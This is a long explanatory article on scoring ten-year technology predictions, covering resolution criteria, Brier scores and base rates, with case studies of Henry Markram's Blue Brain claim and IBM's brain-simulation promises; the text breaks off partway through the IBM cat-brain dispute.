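# The track record of ten-year predictions in AI and technology

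## What a ten-year prediction claims and how to judge one

A ten-year prediction is a public claim that a named technical milestone will arrive in about ten years. The milestone may be an event, such as a first sale, or a capability, such as beating a champion at a board game. Scientists, companies and journalists have made such claims about artificial intelligence since the 1950s, and they make them just as readily about energy, medicine and transport. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that his Blue Brain Project could build a model of the human brain within a decade. The credibility of a new claim depends partly on how often similar claims came true, which is hard to determine because many speakers leave it unclear what they promised.

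### "Five to ten years away"

Slate's *When Is That Breakthrough Technology Coming?* (2017) lists 81 claims about technologies said to be "five to 10 years" away. The oldest, from June 1987, is a chemical engineer's prediction of experimental computers made solely from thin-film chips. The newest are from July 2017, and those in between include claims about solar panels, anti-ageing drugs, flying cars and a kitchen knife that reshapes its handle to fit the hand. According to Slate, the phrase is popular because the date is near enough to excite people and far enough off that almost nobody will come back to complain.

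Carrigan (2023), in *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change*, quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says twenty years is the most comfortable distance for such predictions, partly because the forecaster's career may end at about that time. Bostrom adds that most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use. By contrast, a joke table from the web comic xkcd, transcribed in explain xkcd's *Researcher Translation*, says that when researchers say "ten years" they mean "We haven't finished inventing it yet". If Bostrom is right, a prediction that a technology will have a large impact in ten years deserves more doubt if nobody has built even a prototype than if the technology is already being tested.

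Slate's list cannot be used to estimate a success rate for technology predictions. The writers searched press releases and articles for a phrase to illustrate a cliché, so the list is not a sample of technology claims in general, and they concede that it is too small for definite conclusions. They judged only a few entries, and those only in passing. Most of the entries were too recent to judge, since only 28 of the 81 claims were more than ten years old when the list was published. Some entries do not fit the heading. In March 2017, Google gave itself five years to produce a viable quantum computer. Exxon Mobil and the geneticist Craig Venter said in 2009 that oil from algae was "at least" five to ten years from being commercially viable, which sets a minimum but no deadline, so they would still be right if it became viable in 2040.

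### One claim, two verdicts

In November 1997, *Wired* reported a prediction by Stuart Skorman, the founder of the online video shop Reel.com, that technology would let film fans download movies instantly to their TV or PC screens in the next five to ten years. The article also predicted that Reel.com would be one of the first outlets to offer this. If we take the later date as the deadline, Skorman's prediction had to come true by November 2007 to count as correct.

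The bet on Reel.com failed early. Its owner, Hollywood Entertainment, announced in June 2000 that it would close the online shop, and CNNfn's *For Reel.com, it's The End* (2000) reported that the company had laid off all of the shop's employees. Hollywood Entertainment had planned to turn the site into a video-on-demand service once the technology was ready, but E-Commerce Times' *Curtain Falls on Reel.com* described those plans as "apparently on hold or cancelled".

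The claim about the technology did much better, though the date it came true depends on whether the judge counts the word "instantly". The Christian Science Monitor's *Mainstream movies over the Internet a slow work in progress*, from December 2002, reviewed Movielink, a service that rented out recent studio films over the internet. Each film took one to two hours to download, so a judge who ignores "instantly" can call the claim true five years after Skorman made it. In September 2006 Apple (2006) began selling downloads of more than 75 films. Four months later Netflix (2007) announced that subscribers could watch about 1,000 films and series on their PCs, most of them starting within 10 to 15 seconds. That satisfies "instantly" about ten months before the ten-year deadline. Skorman had said "download" and Netflix streamed its films, but viewers still got what he had promised, a film on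 the screen without a wait.

So one entry contains a hit and a miss, and a judge has to score them separately. The miss is also more specific, because the bet on Reel.com required that company to survive, while any company's success could make Skorman's claim come true.

### Four meanings of "arrived"

Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, said in the same announcement that mainstream adoption of online film watching would take "a number of years". Much of the disagreement over old predictions comes from this gap between a product's arrival and its wide use, and it helps to separate four things a speaker may mean.

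| Meaning | What has to be true | An example from Slate's list |
|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Nothing known rules it out | A virus could in theory carry genes into the inner ear to restore hearing (2017) |
| Achieved in a laboratory | Someone has made it work under controlled conditions | The first experimental computers made solely from thin-film chips (1987) |
| Sold as a product | An ordinary customer can buy it | Plug-in hybrid cars in showrooms (2007) |
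| Widely used | A large share of the relevant people or firms use it | Most hotels adopt keyless entry (2014) |

Someone who puts a date on a prediction usually means more than that the thing is possible in principle. Slate found that forecasters often confuse the invention of a device with its widespread adoption. In its example, the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset was on sale to the public by 2017, but at about $360 it cost too much for most people. Mark Zuckerberg had said in 2014 that virtual reality might take five to ten years to become commonplace, and the sale of a headset is not enough to show whether he was right.

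In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan separates similar stages for AI. A large language model is a method, an AI code editor is a product built on it, and individuals making simple apps with AI are early adopters. Months or decades can pass between one stage and the next. In an example from FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, the question "Will Waymo expand to London?" has no answer until someone decides whether a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger for the self-driving taxi company would count.

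### Promises, conditions and probabilities

Speakers also differ in how firmly they commit themselves. Some of the claims in Slate's list are unconditional, such as a grocery executive's 1998 claim that within five or ten years "all ordering will be online". Others depend on a condition: a heart treatment made from leg-muscle cells could win approval in five to ten years "if the trials go well", and snake-like rescue robots might take as long, "depending on funding". When the condition fails, it is fair to record the prediction as void rather than as a hit or a miss. But funders may refuse money because the project looks weak, and recording the prediction as void then hides a bad forecast. A careful judge reports the count both with and without the void cases.

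A few claims commit the speaker to nothing. In 2005, *MIT Technology Review* wrote that in five to ten years holographic storage could become mainstream "or a colossal flop".

Almost all of these predictions lack a probability. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains why this matters. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the result is good if the forecaster gave each a 50% chance, but poor if they gave each 90%. Words are a bad substitute for the number. The review repeats a story that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy the plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance", and the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

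### The scoring terms

After settling what each claim meant, a judge can calculate the *hit rate*, the share of judged predictions that came true by their stated date. The *base rate* is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*, and it serves as a starting probability for the next case. The *delay ratio* is the actual wait for a milestone divided by the predicted wait, so 1 means on time and 2 means the wait was twice as long as predicted. Instant films on a PC, which Skorman predicted, took about 9.2 years to arrive. The delay ratio is 0.9 against his ten-year limit and 1.8 against his five-year limit, so a judge should say which end of a range the calculation uses.

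*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's own work that illustrates these terms. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and each member wrote down how long the work would take. The estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

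Those similar teams are the reference class, and their base rates are about 60% for finishing at all and zero for finishing within 30 months. The delay ratio for Kahneman's team is between 3.2 and 5.3, depending on whose estimate one uses. The teams that gave up have no delay ratio because they never finished. Averaging only the finished projects therefore makes the record look better than it was, and so does leaving out technologies that never arrived.

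Flyvbjerg recommends a class of past cases broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison, but he admits that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. Past cases may also fail to predict an unprecedented outcome. The board game Go may be an example. In an entry in Slate's list, Dave Churchill estimated in 2017 that AI would need five to ten years to beat professional players of the video game StarCraft. He added that most experts would have said the same about Go a month before the program AlphaGo appeared. If he is right about them, they would have been off by years, with a delay ratio close to zero.

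*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained about half the time. A reader who knew they were overconfident in this range could have lowered those forecasts. But calibration alone does not prove skill. As Open Philanthropy points out, anyone can be perfectly calibrated on fair coin flips by giving heads a 50% chance.

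### A Brier score by hand

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their real opinion. The version now in common use is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's own formula adds the error for "rain" to the error for "no rain", so its scores for yes-or-no events are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

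Suppose that in November 1997 two people had each estimated the probability that three events would happen by November 2007. The probabilities are invented, but the outcomes are real.

| Event | Outcome | Enthusiast | Squared gap | Sceptic | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can watch films instantly on a PC | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Reel.com is among the first to offer it | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
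| Most American households watch films online | 0 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Brier score (average) | | | 0.49 | | 0.07 |

The enthusiast beat the sceptic on the event that happened and lost badly on the other two. The enthusiast's overall score was worse than 0.25, which anyone could get without knowing the subject by answering 50% to everything. Three events are far too few to rank two forecasters.

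Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same forecaster claims certainty, the expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. Brier also compared real forecasts with a simple baseline. Ten rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Forecasting a 30% chance every time, which was exactly how often it rained, would have scored 0.42, so the forecasters had information beyond the base rate.

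None of this works for a claim without a probability. Most public ten-year predictions don't give one, so a judge can use only the hit rate and the delay ratio.

### Steps for judging a claim

Any measure of accuracy is only as good as the *resolution criteria*, the tests fixed in advance that decide whether a prediction came true. Open Philanthropy contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Anyone with the measurements can check the carbon dioxide forecast, but the 1964 forecast doesn't define how accurate "reliable" is.

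Even a precisely worded prediction may be hard to judge. A forecast from 1967 put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Researchers who later tried to check it found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* therefore advises question writers to name an authoritative source that will still exist on the due date, and a fallback in case it does not. If a claim is hard to word precisely, the writer can name a person or panel in advance to rule on it.

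Someone judging an old claim usually has to write the criteria already knowing the outcome. The best safeguard against hindsight bias is to take the criteria from the speaker's original words. The full procedure is as follows.

1. Find the original statement. Note who made it, when, on what condition and with what probability, and split it if it contains more than one claim.
2. Write the resolution criteria: which of the four meanings of "arrived" applies, by what date, and on whose evidence.
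3. Decide between hit, miss, void and undecidable, and record when the milestone came, if it did.
4. Choose a reference class and work out its hit rate and delay ratios, keeping the cases that never arrived.
5. Ask how those cases got into the set, and correct the count if they are not typical.
6. Put a probability on the new claim, and score it when the date comes.

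## Establishing what was promised: the Blue Brain claim of 2009

Henry Markram's prediction is a good first case for this procedure because a full transcript of the talk survives and the deadline passed in 2019. Markram knew the subject well. According to Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, in 1994 he became the first scientist to record from two living neurons at once, using microscopic pipettes to measure the signals between them. He launched the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a Swiss federal university in Lausanne, to reconstruct the mammalian brain in software from laboratory data.

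### The talk and the headlines

In his talk *A brain in a supercomputer*, given at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford on 22 July 2009, Markram (2009) said that his team's mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". The team had finished a proof of concept on a small part of the rodent brain and was now scaling it up to the human brain. He made his prediction in the last few seconds of the talk. He hoped his listeners were "at least partly convinced" that "it is not impossible to build a brain", and then said, "We can do it within 10 years". He added that "if we do succeed", the team would in ten years send TED "a hologram to talk to you".

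The hedges qualify less of the prediction than they seem to. "Not impossible" means only that a brain model is possible in principle, which is the weakest of the four meanings of "arrived". "We can do it" is a little softer than "we will", but the sentence that gives the date includes no condition or probability. "If we do succeed" allows for failure, but it applies only to the hologram. If the team had no brain model by July 2019, a judge would record the hologram prediction as void and the brain prediction as a miss.

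News reports made the claim firmer. Fildes's BBC article, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, referred to a "detailed, functional artificial human brain" within ten years and quoted Markram as saying "a human brain" where the transcript has "a brain". The word "functional" does not occur in the talk, but New Atlas also used it in a headline, *Scientist predicts functional artificial brain in 10 years*. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, about Markram's quarrel with IBM over a simulated cat brain, repeated the BBC's version of the quotation. An early version on BBC News also said that Markram had already "built" elements of a rat brain, which the BBC later changed to "simulated".

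The added "human" makes little difference, because Markram's opening sentence had already named the human brain. But "functional" adds a second test, since a model could contain every neuron and still do nothing that anyone would recognise as thinking. The BBC had some justification for adding it, because a talking hologram suggests a model with a mind, and Markram had gone further sixteen months earlier. "In ten years, this computer will be talking to us," he told Lehrer (2008), in *Out of the Blue*. When Lehrer asked whether a complete model would be conscious of itself, Markram answered, "When I say everything, I mean everything".

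His later account was more modest. On the tenth anniversary of the talk, *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (Yong, 2019) reported Markram's explanation that he had never meant the simulation to do much of anything. It was to be a test bed on which scientists could try out hypotheses without experimenting on animals. In the 2009 talk he had already given an end to animal experiments and better treatments for mental disorder as reasons for the project, and the summary of an article by Markram (2012) proposed using a simulated brain in place of the real one in drug trials. But in the talk these were reasons for building a model of the human brain, so a smaller tool with the same uses would not be what he promised.

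Eilif Muller, a Blue Brain scientist, remembered Markram's prediction as depending on funding, but the talk contains no such condition. Noah Hutton, a film-maker who followed the project for ten years, asked Muller about the date. According to the transcript of Hutton's documentary *In Silico* from Film Platform (2021), Muller replied that Markram had said ten years "if you give me enough money". Hutton could not recall any mention of money. A judge who relied on Muller's memory might have recorded the prediction as void.

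### What the team had in 2009

The proof of concept was a model of one *neocortical column* from a rat. The neocortex is the outer layer of the mammalian brain, and some neuroscientists think it consists largely of one small circuit, the column, repeated many times. The team built the model, which had about 10,000 neurons, in three stages.

Markram said that his group had spent 15 years dissecting the rodent neocortex and recording the types, shapes and positions of its neurons. The team used these records to make three-dimensional digital models of tens of thousands of neurons.

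The team then had to infer the wiring, because nobody had traced every connection in a real column. It packed the digital neurons into a virtual column, where their branches crossed at millions of points, and treated each crossing as a place where a *synapse*, a junction between two neurons, could form. The column ended up with about 10 million synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes how the project wired its later models. Software places the cells at the densities that experimenters have reported, connects two neurons wherever their branches come close enough, and then removes connections until the density of synapses matches measurements from real tissue.

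Equations then made the model run. Markram credited them to two Nobel laureates from Cambridge, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley. In its simplest form, their equation for the voltage V across a piece of a neuron's membrane is:

C × dV/dt = I − Σ gᵢ (V − Eᵢ)

C is the membrane's ability to store charge, and I is the current flowing in from synapses and from neighbouring parts of the cell. Each term in the sum is the current through one type of ion channel, a pore for charged atoms. The conductance gᵢ measures how easily the atoms pass, and Eᵢ is the voltage at which their net flow stops. Some conductances change with the voltage, which is why a neuron can fire a sudden pulse. Blue Brain divided each neuron into many compartments, solved such equations for each, and adjusted the channels until the model cell fired like real cells in a dish.

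Markram said that simulating one neuron took about one laptop's worth of computing power, so the team used an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer with 10,000 processors. According to Film Platform's transcript, some time after the talk Muller showed Hutton a larger simulation in which four seconds of brain activity had taken eight hours to compute, which is 7,200 times slower than real time.

### The gap to a human brain

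A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Dividing by the size of the 2009 model gives the gap:

86,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 8,600,000

To reach the size of a human brain in ten years, the team had to make the model about 4.9 times larger every year, or double it roughly every five months. By Markram's rule of thumb, the finished model would have needed the computing power of 86 billion 2009 laptops.

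Copying the column would not have been enough either. Markram told his audience that the human neocortex has about a million columns. At 10,000 neurons each, they would contain 10 billion neurons, or about 12% of the brain's 86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a different layout, so Markram's team would have needed separate models for it. The 2009 column was also a rat's, and data on human neurons were much scarcer.

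### From the promise to its due date

In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal for a much larger successor, the Human Brain Project, as one of two research programmes to receive up to €1 billion each. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Markram said that the project could reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of its cells within a decade, which moved the deadline from 2019 to 2023. The neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky predicted the opposite. "Nothing will come close to it in a decade," he said in The New York Times, as quoted in Scientific American's *Do Big New Brain Projects Make Sense*.

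The project was in trouble within a year. In 2014 its three-person executive committee, which included Markram, cut a large part of the research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, and a network of 18 laboratories left. Neuroscientists then wrote to the Commission, calling it "not a well conceived or implemented project". The letter had more than 150 signatures according to Scientific American and almost 800 according to Yong's article, probably because people kept signing after it appeared. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics, and in February 2015 the project's board replaced the executive committee with a larger body. Markram lost the leadership of the Human Brain Project but kept Blue Brain, which had separate Swiss funding.

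Blue Brain published its main result, a reconstruction of about 30,000 rat neurons, in the journal Cell in October 2015. The model had three times as many neurons as in 2009, or one for every 2.9 million in a human brain. In Film Platform's transcript, Hutton reports that the neuroscientist Cori Bargmann called the paper an "amazing tour de force" but considered such simulations to be in their infancy. He also reports that Zach Mainen, who had co-written the protest letter, found nothing striking in it except the amount of work. The project had also tried to connect its simulated tissue to a virtual mouse that might find its way through a maze, but progress was slow, and the published tests compared electrical activity instead.

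By July 2019 Blue Brain had a model of a whole mouse neocortex with about 10 million neurons, according to Hutton. The number of neurons had grown a thousandfold in ten years, or doubled every year, but the model was still 8,600 times too small for a human brain. It had no body and showed no behaviour. Yong concluded that Markram "did not succeed". Markram replied by email that political resistance had slowed the project considerably but not stopped it, and this time he gave no date.

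The timing of the protest counts against that explanation. If the model had grown at the steady rate the promise required, it would have reached about 29 million neurons by July 2014, when the dispute was beginning. The paper published 15 months later described a model of 30,000. Growth need not be steady, and a published reconstruction may lag behind what a laboratory can run, but a delay that large had begun before the protest.

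### How both projects ended

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after receiving €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. By then it had long been mainly a provider of data and software, and its main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform for brain research. Scientific American reported that the project had not achieved its goal of simulating the whole human brain.

Blue Brain ran until the end of 2024, but its target had shrunk. Technology Networks' *Simulating the Brain* reports that around 2020 its leaders were aiming for a draft of the whole mouse brain by 2024 to 2028, and puts the project's Swiss government funding at 20 million francs a year. In the project's final year, its *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defined success as overcoming most of the major obstacles to reconstructing mouse brains semi-automatically. On its website, the project now describes its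 mission as complete because it developed the main algorithms for building digital copies of the brain. Neither definition mentions a finished human brain. A successor, the Open Brain Institute, offers the project's models and tools to other researchers.

| Year of claim | Milestone | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The Blue Brain computer talks to us | 2018 | Miss |
| 2009 | The team builds a brain | 2019 | Miss |
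| 2013 | The Human Brain Project simulates the human brain at cell level | 2023 | Miss |
| 2014 | A detailed reconstruction of the mouse brain | 2018 | Miss |
| About 2020 | A draft of the whole mouse brain | 2024–2028 | Depends on what counts as a draft |

Markram made the 2014 claim to Hutton during the dispute over the letter. The last row is hard to settle. The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* reports that the project has modelled 70 million neurons, about the number in a mouse brain. But the most significant recent release that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is a 2024 model of part of the rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

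### What simulations had reached by 2025

Other teams had meanwhile simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains by making each neuron much simpler. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. Each neuron is a single point, with no branches or compartments, that adds up its inputs and fires when their sum passes a threshold. Brain scans supplied the density of neurons in each region and the likelihood of a connection between regions, but no scan of a living person can show individual synapses.

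Lu and colleagues tuned the model to scans of people looking at pictures, and its simulated scan signal then correlated with the real one at 0.75 across the cortex. Since the model had been fitted to such scans, the match is weak evidence that it works the way a brain does. An earlier model by Yamazaki and colleagues covered only the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, and ran 578 times slower than real time. Zanichelli and colleagues treat both as feasibility studies of whether a supercomputer could handle a network of this size.

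The same paper reserves the word *emulation* for a model that reproduces a brain's outputs because it has the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, and counts a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. By late 2025 nobody had come near this for a human. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see its synapses was about one cubic millimetre. It contained some 16,000 cells, and in the original release people had checked and corrected the computer's tracing of only 104 of them. Imaging a whole human brain this way within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel.

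### Scoring the claim under three readings

| Reading | Test | July 2019 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full human brain model | A detailed, realistic model of about 86 billion neurons | Miss | Not reached |
| A model that behaves like a person | The brain model can hold a conversation | Miss | Not reached |
| A useful research tool | Scientists learn things from it | Hit on a lenient test | Hit on a lenient test |

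The full model is the fairest reading, because it uses Markram's own description of the mission. The prediction is a miss on that reading, with a delay ratio of at least 1.6, since more than 16 years had passed by late 2025. A more lenient reading would drop "detailed, realistic" and accept any simulation with enough neurons. The model by Lu and colleagues, from about 2023, would then count, for a delay ratio of about 1.4, but the prediction would still be a miss, and a different team would have done the work. The most generous reading takes "a brain" literally and accepts any mammal's. Blue Brain would have missed that too, because its 2019 model covered only the mouse neocortex.

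The evidence for reading the promise as one about behaviour is the hologram, the BBC's word "functional" and the 2008 remark about a talking computer. Computers can now hold fluent conversations, but the chatbots were trained on text and contain no model of anyone's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar case to show what does not count as emulation. A language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up.

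The third reading is the easiest to satisfy, so it gives the most favourable result. Researchers have used Blue Brain's models and software, so the project passes if any use counts. It does worse against the uses Markram named in the talk. Neither Yong nor Hutton credits the model with replacing animal experiments or producing a treatment for a mental disorder. The criteria for this research-tool reading also come from a description given ten years later, when everyone knew the result.

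Sompolinsky's forecast that nothing would "come close" is a hit, with one reservation. The goal he was dismissing was to reverse-engineer the brain, and the model by Lu and colleagues falls far short of that because its connections come from regional averages. Someone could still argue that the model came close, because it simulates 86 billion neurons.

### Whether the approach could have worked

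Defenders of the two projects point first to their output. Blue Brain lists more than 280 papers and preprints, over 400 open software repositories and an atlas of the cells in all 737 regions of the mouse brain. BioTechniques' *The Human Brain Project* credits the European project with over 3,000 papers and more than 160 digital tools. Its researchers mapped about 200 structures of the human brain and began a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. An independent panel assessed the European project's ten years for the European Commission and reached a strongly positive conclusion, according to Global Neurology Academy's *Expert Report* (2024).

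Counts of papers and tools are a poor measure of how much anyone learned, and Yong found that the people he contacted struggled to name a major contribution by the Human Brain Project. The case for Blue Brain's methods is stronger. Zanichelli and colleagues say that its techniques for combining scattered data substantially informed later models of the mouse brain. In Blue Brain's late rat model, the activity that followed a simulated touch to the whiskers matched recordings from living animals to within milliseconds. By silencing chosen neurons in the model, the team also reproduced the results of experiments that had used light to switch off neurons in real animals.

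The critics' main objection is to the model's wiring. Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, told Hutton that Blue Brain's neurons were realistic but the connections between them were highly unrealistic, and he called brain simulation "a waste of time" for that reason. Jeff Lichtman, who studies neural wiring, said he saw no way to get it right without looking at how some real neurons connect. Markram answered, according to Film Platform's transcript, that the whole challenge is to find the least one has to measure. He had offered some evidence for this in the 2009 talk, reporting that when the team moved or swapped neurons in the model, the individual connections changed but the overall pattern did not. That shows that the model's wiring rule gives stable results, but not that real brains follow the rule. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that connecting neurons by closeness may miss more complex rules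 of organisation.

A model of this kind can also match the data for the wrong reasons, because it has so many adjustable quantities that very different settings can produce similar activity. Some of the matches were less independent than they look. The late rat model recreated five laboratory experiments, but the team had used two of them to calibrate it and had filled gaps in the rat data with measurements from mice. Seung had asked Hutton how anyone would tell a wrong activity pattern from a right one, and what milestones would show progress. He thought such milestones were "completely missing". The project could have met that objection in 2009 by publishing resolution criteria for each stage.

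Other critics doubted that even a perfect copy would explain much. Mainen compared the method to putting the pieces of a broken watch back in place, which works only if you know what all the pieces are. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay told Yong that the plan was circular, because scientists would already need to understand the brain very well to build a simulation good enough for testing their ideas. These objections to the model's value should not affect how the prediction is scored, since Markram could have built a brain model on time even if scientists learned nothing from it.

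The missed deadline shows that the critics were right about the date. It is still unclear whether the approach could work with more time, because nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful model needs. The most successful whole-brain models so far are of much smaller animals, and were built in the order Seung and Lichtman recommended, with the wiring mapped first. Researchers have traced the connections of an entire adult fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on this map correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond.

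## Deciding whether a milestone was met: IBM's claim of 2011

Markram's prediction failed because nobody built what he had described. A prediction IBM made in the same period is harder to score, because the company simulated six times as many neurons as a human brain contains in November 2012, years before its deadline. IBM had made at least two promises, and whether that run met the milestone depends on which one is used.

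### What IBM said

John Kelly, IBM's director of research, presented the company's plans on Capitol Hill in early October 2011. According to Talking Points Memo's *IBM Projects It Will Have World's Most Powerful Supercomputer in Two Years*, IBM was working on a "cognitive computer" with DARPA, the US military's research agency. It would simulate as many neurons as a human brain, "upwards of 100 billion", using much less energy than Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year. Kelly said that Watson drew 85 kilowatts and a human brain 20 watts. IBM expected to finish in ten years, which puts the deadline in October 2021.

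The press reports are a weak basis for exact criteria. Talking Points Memo quoted Kelly on the power figures but paraphrased him on the number of neurons and the date. Its reporter also wrote that IBM had simulated 256 neurons on a single transistor, but IBM had used a single chip. McMillan's *IBM Aims to Build Artificial Human Brain Within 10 Years* took the story from Talking Points Memo, so it is not independent evidence. Pierce's *IBM's next decade* described a machine that would emulate the brain's neurons and synapses while "getting closer to" its power efficiency. Watson used 4,250 times as much power as a brain, so almost any improvement on it would meet that test. Kelly was more modest in Melbourne the same month. iTnews' *IBM eyes brain-like computing* reported only his forecast that the next decade would bring extremely fast devices that learned and recognised patterns.

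DARPA's SyNAPSE programme, which began in 2008, aimed instead at *neuromorphic* electronics, meaning hardware that borrows its design from the brain. In late 2011, Scientific American's *A Chip that Thinks Like a Brain* described the goal as a processor with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. A human brain has about that many synapses but more than eight times as many neurons. IBM wanted the system to fit into two litres and run on one kilowatt.

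IBM's other promise was about software on an ordinary supercomputer. Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's SyNAPSE team, made it two years before Kelly's briefing. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, wrote that in 2019 "a near real-time human-scale simulation may become possible". The claim was firmer by November 2011, when Fischetti (2011), in *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*, reported that IBM expected to need 880,000 processors to rival the human cortex and hoped to get there by 2019. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Computers Get Brains* included a still stronger prediction, that a computer could "go brain-to-brain with a human being" by 2020, though its writer found that a bit optimistic.

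Readers in 2011 had good reason to doubt this. In August, less than two months before Kelly's briefing, IBM had shown its first two prototype chips, each with 256 neurons, which could play Pong and steer a simulated car through a maze. The Associated Press report *IBM pursues chips that behave like brains* (Robertson, 2011) warned that a computer with the power of the human brain was "not yet near" and that the chips might need a decade or longer to reach products.

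### The calculation behind 2019

Modha's date came from a chart of supercomputer speeds since the early 1990s, which his team extended by ten years. In 2009 the team had simulated about 4.5% of the human cortex. Getting to 100% meant a factor of about 22, or roughly four and a half doublings:

100 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 22 ≈ 2^4.5

Running the model in real time was a much bigger step, because the 2009 simulation ran 83 times slower than a brain. A computer would have to be about 1,800 times as fast (22 × 83). IBM's figures imply a similar increase. The 2009 machine delivered 0.5 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), and Modha estimated that simulating a human cortex in real time would need more than 1,000 petaflops. That is more than 2,000 times as much, or about 11 doublings.

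The expected date is the starting date plus the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time. Counting from November 2009 gives these results:

| Computing power doubles every | Full size reached | Full size in real time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2014 | 2020 |
| 18 months | 2016 | 2026 |
| 2 years | 2018 | 2031 |
| 3 years | 2023 | 2042 |

A simulation of the right size was fairly likely by 2019, since a doubling every 27 months would have been enough. Running it in real time required computers to double in speed every 11 months for a decade. If each doubling took 18 months instead of 12, the result would arrive more than five years later.

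The date also depends on the measure used. IBM compared its model with a cortex of 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. The cat-scale model that Modha described in 2009 had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses. Scientific American's *The brain, solved* gives the whole brain some 100 trillion synapses. By that figure, the model had 8.6% of the brain's synapses, but it had only 1.9% of its neurons. If computing power doubles every two years, a model would match the whole brain in synapses at the end of 2016 and in neurons in 2021.

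The team's computers grew faster than the forecast required. *1014* (Modha, 2012) lists the machines the team used. Their main memory rose from 144 terabytes in November 2009 to 1.5 petabytes (about 1,500 terabytes) in October 2012, doubling about every ten months. But the number of processor cores rose by exactly the same factor, so the whole gain in memory came from using a machine with more cores. That kind of growth depends on somebody paying for ever larger computers.

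None of these curves describes progress in neuroscience. Modha acknowledged in 2009 that the field did not yet have "a recipe of how to wire up a cognitive system", and there was no trend line to predict when it would.

### The quarrel over a cat

The 4.5% figure was in dispute. In November 2009 Modha's team announced a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex, and won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing. Markram, whose own model had far fewer but much more detailed neurons, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer. He called the announcement a "hoax" and a "scam", and said the simulation was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity", according to eWeek.

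Markram's technical objection was that IBM had used *point neurons*, which have no branches and also appear in the later model by Lu and colleagues. He said such a model leaves out 99.999% of the brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as 'Hoax' by Rival Scientist* (2009), which summarizes a New York Times story. Markram had a competing interest, since he was promising a human brain for the same year as Modha. But Modha agreed that the simulation was not as powerful as a cat's brain in function. He said so before the announcement, and he wrote on his blog that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reported that he had corrected every journalist who interviewed him, saying it was a "cat-SCALE simulation", not a cat brain.

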